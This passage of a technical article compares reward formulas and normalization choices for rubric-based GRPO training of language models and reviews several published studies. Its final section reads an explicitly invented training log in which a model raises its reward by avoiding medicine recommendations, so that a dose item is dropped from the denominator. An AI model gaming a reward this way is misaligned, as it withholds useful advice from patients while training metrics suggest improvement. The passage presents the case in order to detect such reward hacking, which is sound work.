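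That second change also complicates the comparison in *RAGEN-2*. Wang and colleagues trained a 3B model on four tasks, and GRPO averaged 67.5% success against 55.8% for Dr. GRPO. Almost the whole gap comes from FrozenLake, a navigation game with random slips, where GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point. The result conflicts with what the paper's noise bound might suggest, but a confounded difference on one task isn't strong evidence for dividing by the standard deviation.

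### Options between dividing and not dividing

A designer can divide by the group's standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.05, the group that earned 58, 60, 60 and 62 gets advantages of −0.4, 0, 0 and +0.4, while the group that earned 40, 60, 60 and 80 keeps −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The second group's nonzero advantages are then 3.5 times as large as the first's. They would be the same size under GRPO and 10 times as large under Dr. GRPO. The minimum has a consistent meaning only if the rewards are normalized, so the choice of Z affects the advantages again.

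Wang and colleagues instead leave out the groups with the least variation. They rank prompts by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With GRPO, this raised success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. In another FrozenLake experiment, the benefit of filtering disappeared when 80% or more of the game's moves were random, because high variance no longer indicated useful differences.

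This filter would favor prompts with short rubrics. With independent items at p = 0.5, a 4-item rubric has 6.25 times the reward variance of a 25-item rubric, although noise makes up the same share of the variance in both. To avoid this, a team could rank each prompt only against others with rubrics of similar length.

Ge and colleagues' variant, IS-GRPO, keeps the division but samples prompts in proportion to a running estimate of their standard deviation. Prompts with a small standard deviation come up less often but get a larger step when they do, so the average update points in the same direction as it would without the division. On the 7B model with mostly solved problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, compared with 86.1% for no division and 85.9% for ordinary GRPO. With rubric rewards, it would limit how often training enlarges the small reward differences in a nearly tied group, but the division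 would still enlarge them in full whenever that group's prompt was sampled.

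## Comparing reward formulas and checking a training run

Several teams have trained models on rewards that modify or replace the plain ratio S/Z. None of the experiments below compares two runs that differ only in how they normalize, so their gains can't be credited to normalization. Under standard GRPO, changing a Z that the whole group shares has no effect, so any gain there must come from another difference between the runs or from chance.

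### Separate penalties and a bonus for long rubrics

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* reports the largest gain. The study trained Qwen3-14B on heart questions from the medical data that Gunjal and colleagues published, with one prompt and six responses at each of 1,000 steps. Both of its own rewards use the two separate ratios described earlier, E/Z for positive points and V/P for penalties. The first, called Complexity, also depends on the number of items n:

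R = 20 × x^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) / log 26), where x = max(0, E/Z − 0.5 × V/P)

The second, called Hybrid, leaves out n and adds a bonus for a perfect response:

R = max(0, 15 × E/Z − 4.5 × V/P) + 5 if the response earns every positive point and no penalty

The table gives accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.362 |
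| Plain normalized sum | 0.396 |
| One overall rating | 0.412 |
| Hybrid | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.502 |

A plain normalized reward was therefore among the baselines, and Complexity beat it by 0.106. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts (p < 0.00001). The study also reports F1 scores, but they add no separate evidence because each equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy.

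The rubric-size term can't explain the gain. It multiplies rewards by 1.11 for a 5-item rubric and by 1.18 for an 18-item one. The study argues that meeting 17 of 18 items is a greater achievement than meeting 5 of 5, and that a higher reward for it produces a larger update. But all six responses to a prompt share the same rubric size, so the multiplier cancels when the study's version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Hybrid has no such term and did about as well (p = 0.928).

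The exponent still changes the advantages after group normalization, but only slightly. Raising rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 to the power 1.2 changes their advantages from −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 to −1.39, −0.02, −0.02 and +1.44. Hybrid's bonus rarely applied, since only 21 of 6,000 stored training responses were perfect.

The runs also differed in item weights and answer length. The plain baseline replaced the dataset's points with fixed weights for each category of item, from 0.3 for optional items to 1.0 for essential ones. The new rewards led to longer answers. The Hybrid and Complexity models took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 6 for the model trained on the plain sum, and the study suggests that shorter answers cover fewer items. The effect of the penalties is hard to judge, because an illustrative rubric in the study assigns −2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe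 medication instructions". A grader that marked this item as present would penalize a safe answer. If the training data contained such items and the grader marked them this way, a larger penalty term would penalize safe answers more.

A clinician judged 61% of 56 answers from the Complexity model acceptable, but did not review answers from the baselines. The study supports its training pipeline as a whole, but doesn't show that separate normalization or the size term improved the model.

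### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Yazdani and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same data, starting model, grader and GRPO code for every reward. Their method treats rubric items like questions on a school test. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z passes the item with probability Φ(a × (z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the estimate of z that best fits all of the response's verdicts together with a prior that pulls estimates toward zero.

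Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard item, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. Three responses each pass two items.

| Items passed | Ratio with equal weights | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Easy and hard | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The last response gets the lowest estimate because failing an easy item is strong evidence of low quality. The formula contains neither Z nor the designer's points, so a 5-point item and a 1-point item with the same difficulty and discrimination affect the estimate equally. That may be a drawback when the points express a judgment about harm.

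A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the item's text. Yazdani and colleagues tested a frozen version of this network and one that kept learning from new verdicts. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with eight responses per prompt and averaged the normalized points score over four sets of test prompts.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.0 |
| Plain points ratio | 73.8 |
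| Estimated quality, parameters from observed pass rates | 73.8–73.9 |
| Estimated quality, frozen network | 75.2 |
| Estimated quality, network updated during training | 75.5 |

The best version gained 1.7 points over the plain ratio. The gain disappeared when the same kind of reward used difficulties from observed pass rates and a discrimination of 1 for every item. The improvement seems to depend on predicting item parameters from text, not just on replacing the ratio. Longer answers don't explain it, because the new reward produced shorter answers than the plain ratio did.

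The best version made almost no difference with two other starting models. The average share of items met was 0.2 points lower than with the plain ratio on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between runs. A gain of 1.7 points on one of three models is promising, but more runs could give a different result.

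The same method can save grading time by estimating which items would be most informative about the current responses and grading those first. The frozen version scored 73.9 with half the usual number of items graded, about the same as the plain ratio with every item graded. Grading a random half lowered the plain ratio's score to 71.4, so the savings come from choosing informative items rather than from the smaller denominator.

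### Weights that follow the verdicts

A gentler change keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weights during training. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an item's importance to people from its current usefulness for training. Its method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation but shifts weight during training toward items on which the model's responses differ. DIVA, which Yazdani and colleagues also tested, grades each item on a continuous scale and weights it by the variance of its scores across responses.

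Suppose four of eight responses to the parent's question say when to see a doctor, while only one states the maximum dose. The verdicts have variances of 0.25 and 0.11. Multiplying the original weights of 3 and 2 by these variances would give new weights of 0.75 and 0.22. Advice on seeing a doctor would then count 3.4 times as much as the dose, up from 1.5 times.

In the comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R scored 74.7, fixed weights 73.8 and DIVA 73.1. Other teams' results for POW3R are less favorable. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that POW3R averaged 52.98 on four writing and conversation benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, while ordinary GRPO averaged 54.77. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 35.30 and 38.28. Those GRPO runs used one overall score per response, so the methods differed in the type of grading as well as the weights. *Rubric Dropout*, discussed earlier,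 also found that POW3R fell behind ordinary GRPO late in training.

Any gain or loss from reweighting in these methods comes from how they distribute weight among items, since a change in overall scale cancels. A team that tries one should keep reporting scores under the original human weights, as Tyagi and colleagues do. Otherwise the training curve could rise because the program had moved weight toward easier items.

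### Scaling each item within the group

Shen and colleagues propose a reward based on comparisons between responses. For each item, the grader compares every pair of the eight responses to a prompt, and each response gets a win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. The program then calculates the reward in four steps.

1. It divides the win rates for each item by the square root of the sum of their squares.
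2. It multiplies each item's scaled results by a weight that combines the designer's weight with a measure of how much the results vary and how little they overlap with those for other items.
3. It takes the best and worst result on each item to form two reference profiles.
4. It measures each response's distance to both profiles. The reward is the distance to the worst profile divided by the sum of the two distances.

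The first step is a form of normalization, but with eight responses it can change the relative weight of two items by at most 20%. Win rates on an item always average 0.5 across the group, so the divisor is between 1.41, when every comparison is a tie, and 1.69, when the responses form a strict ranking. In the paper's worked example, a group of eight poems, the four divisors range only from 1.56 to 1.66.

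The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on the four benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.02 |
| Full method, with fixed reference profiles | 60.81 |
| Weighted average of the win rates | 59.83 |
| Full method, with separate item scores instead of comparisons | 57.86 |
| GDPO | 55.62 |
| GRPO with one overall score | 54.77 |

Comparing responses directly seems to account for much of the improvement over GRPO, because the same calculation on separate scores averaged 5.16 points less. The closest test of the formula itself is the weighted average of the win rates, which scored 3.19 points below the full method. This test removes both the scaling and the distance calculation, but the scaling can have little effect, so removing the distance calculation is more likely to have caused the drop.

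Using the best and worst results in the group as reference profiles is also a kind of normalization, and replacing them with fixed profiles lowered the average by 2.21 points. Normalization in this broad sense may therefore have helped somewhat. But it is based on results within a group and is unrelated to achievable points, because every item applies to every response.

GDPO, which normalizes each item separately, beat GRPO by 0.85 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.03 points on Qwen2.5-7B. It also used item scores where GRPO used an overall score, so either the separate normalization or the item scores could explain these small gains.

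The same model graded responses in training and in the benchmarks, so some of the full method's advantage may reflect that grader's preferences. The full method also makes 112 grading calls per group, compared with 8 for giving each response one overall score. A version that covers all the items in one call per pair needs 28 calls and averaged 62.23.

### Training on the plain normalized score

Rao and Callison-Burch used *Autorubric*'s normalized score, clipped to between 0 and 1, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions. They chose 402 prompts with similar rubric sizes and held out 81 of them for validation. Training lasted 50 steps, and grading cost about $12.

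The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, the best of ten checkpoints. Perfect responses increased from 21 to 30 of 81. Average response length fell by 33%, so the model didn't raise its score by writing more. On the training prompts, the score rose until the third of five passes through the data and then declined.

Rao and Callison-Burch selected the checkpoint on the same 81 prompts they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. When they generated new responses from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.243). Because both the responses and the grader had changed, this check can't show whether the first grader was too generous. Grading the first set of responses with GPT-5.4-mini would have separated the effects of the two changes.

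The run shows that the normalized score can serve as a reward without obvious trouble. No comparison run used raw points or another denominator, so the gain doesn't show whether normalization helped. The rubrics were also similar in size, which would have made any effect of the denominator across prompts harder to see.

### Testing other formulas on stored verdicts

A team can learn a lot about its denominator and its rule for inapplicable items without training another model. The procedure below follows from the formulas in earlier sections, but no published experiment seems to have tested it as a whole.

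1. Store every response with its prompt, training step and rubric version. For each item, store the weight and the verdict (met, not met, does not apply or cannot be determined), along with the reason for any grading failure. The reward alone isn't enough, because 0.5 could mean 5/10 or 4/8.
2. Recompute the rewards and advantages under other denominators, with and without a floor, and under each rule for inapplicable items.
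3. Count the groups whose best response changes, and the responses whose advantage changes sign.
4. Grade a sample of the same responses again with the original formula, and make the same counts. This shows how many changes come from grader noise alone.

In this example, four responses to the parent's question form a group. Only (b) and (c) recommend a medicine, and only (b) makes a false claim. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage.

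| Response | Item 3 dropped | Item 3 failed | Item 3 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct answer, no medicine | 0.625, +1.02 | 0.5, +0.23 | 0.7, +1.51 |
| (b) Meets items 1 to 3, but makes a false claim | 0.6, +0.76 | 0.6, +1.15 | 0.6, +0.30 |
| (c) Correct answer, medicine without a maximum dose | 0.5, −0.25 | 0.5, +0.23 | 0.5, −0.90 |
| (d) Only when to see a doctor, no medicine | 0.375, −1.52 | 0.3, −1.61 | 0.5, −0.90 |

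Response (a) scores highest if the program drops item 3 or counts it as passed when it doesn't apply. If the program counts it as failed, (b) scores highest despite its false claim. Training would make response (c) less probable under two of these rules and more probable under the third.

The correlation between two sets of advantages is another possible measure. Yazdani and colleagues use it to compare partial with full grading. Here, the advantages from dropping item 3 and from counting it as failed have a correlation of 0.87, even though the best response changes. A team that relied on the correlation alone could miss this.

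The counts are reliable only with enough groups. If switching formulas changes the best response in 60 of 500 groups, the rate is 12%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This margin assumes that the groups are independent, so the sample should contain many different prompts. If grading the same responses again changes the best response in 10% of groups, the choice of formula matters little more than grader noise. If regrading changes it in only 2%, the formula's effect is worth examining.

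We can test the code on groups with a shared Z, because S/Z and S should give the same GRPO advantages there, apart from the small effect of ε. If they don't, the code may add another term to the reward or contain an error.

The heart-medicine study compared eight reward formulas by applying them to stored verdicts on 6,000 training responses. Pass/fail grading gave a reward above zero for only 0.35% of the responses. The two new formulas, Hybrid and Complexity, each did so for 62.2%, but so did a simple linear score.

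The study's figures also suggest that its code may not match its published formula. The average linear score was 3.73. If that score runs from 0 to 20, as the study's reward scale suggests, the published Complexity formula can't average more than 3.73 × 1.2 = 4.48 on the same responses, but the reported average is 5.55. Recomputing rewards from stored verdicts before a long run would reveal such a mismatch.

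Recomputed rewards show only how another formula would have scored these responses. A model trained under that formula would gradually come to write different ones. Two formulas that agree on early responses may still produce models that behave differently.

### Four measures to track during training

Averages over the whole batch can hide the problems described in earlier sections, so a team should record four further measures at regular steps.

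- The share of rewards at exactly zero. If the program clips negative totals, it should also record how many of these rewards were negative before clipping.
- The share of groups without variation. Groups where every response scores near 1 suggest that the rubric has become too easy, while groups where every response scores 0 suggest that it is too hard or that clipping has removed the differences.
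- The rate at which the grader marks each item inapplicable. A rate averaged over all items could stay flat while one item's rate rises and another's falls.
- The spread of Z within groups, measured as a standard deviation.

When an item's condition depends only on the prompt, the last two measures test for errors. Such an item should never make Z vary within a group. If its inapplicable rate changes between steps on a fixed set of prompts, the grader or selector has changed its answers, because the model's responses can't affect the condition.

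Some spread in Z is normal when an item's condition depends on the response. But the spread can also fall for a bad reason. If no response to the fever prompt recommends a medicine, every response has a Z of 8 and the spread is zero. A team therefore has to check the spread together with the inapplicable rate.

### Reading an invented log

Suppose a team trains on fever questions for which a good answer recommends a medicine. The team drops item 3 when that item doesn't apply. Every 100 steps, it samples groups of eight responses to a fixed set of prompts. The numbers below are invented.

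| Step | Item 3 inapplicable | Maximum dose stated when a medicine is recommended | Score on the other items | Average reward, item 3 dropped | Average reward, item 3 failed | Typical spread of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 45% | 42% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 70% | 41% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 90% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

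The reward used in training rises from 0.69 to 0.74 because the model recommends medicines less often, which removes item 3 from more denominators. The model hasn't improved on the other items, and when it recommends a medicine, it still states the maximum dose only about 40% of the time. This pattern suggests avoidance, which would increase the reward even at the start of training because the score on the other items is already well above the chance of stating the dose.

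If item 3 is counted as failed when it doesn't apply, the reward falls over the same steps, from 0.66 to 0.61. Both rewards are computed from the same verdicts, so their opposite trends come entirely from the rule for inapplicable items. The share of all responses that state a maximum dose falls more sharply, from 80% × 40% = 32% to 10% × 40% = 4%.

That overall share matters because the dose column can mislead by itself. Suppose the inapplicable rate had risen from 20% to 60% while the share of medicine recommendations with a maximum dose had doubled from 40% to 80%. The share of all responses that recommended a medicine and stated its maximum dose would have stayed at 32% (80% × 40% before, 40% × 80% after). The model might only have stopped recommending medicines in the cases where it used to leave out the dose, without learning to state doses.

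Before changing the reward, the team should rule out a fault in the grader. A person can read 50 responses from step 0 and 50 from step 300 and mark whether each recommends a medicine. If the share of responses without a recommendation rises in these labels too, the change in behavior is real. If it doesn't, the grader has started to miss recommendations, perhaps because the model now words them differently.

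The team also has to decide whether the change is harmful. It is harmful on these prompts because a good answer would recommend a medicine. If some prompts had involved children who didn't need one, a rising inapplicable rate could partly reflect better judgment, and the team would have to examine the two kinds of prompt separately.
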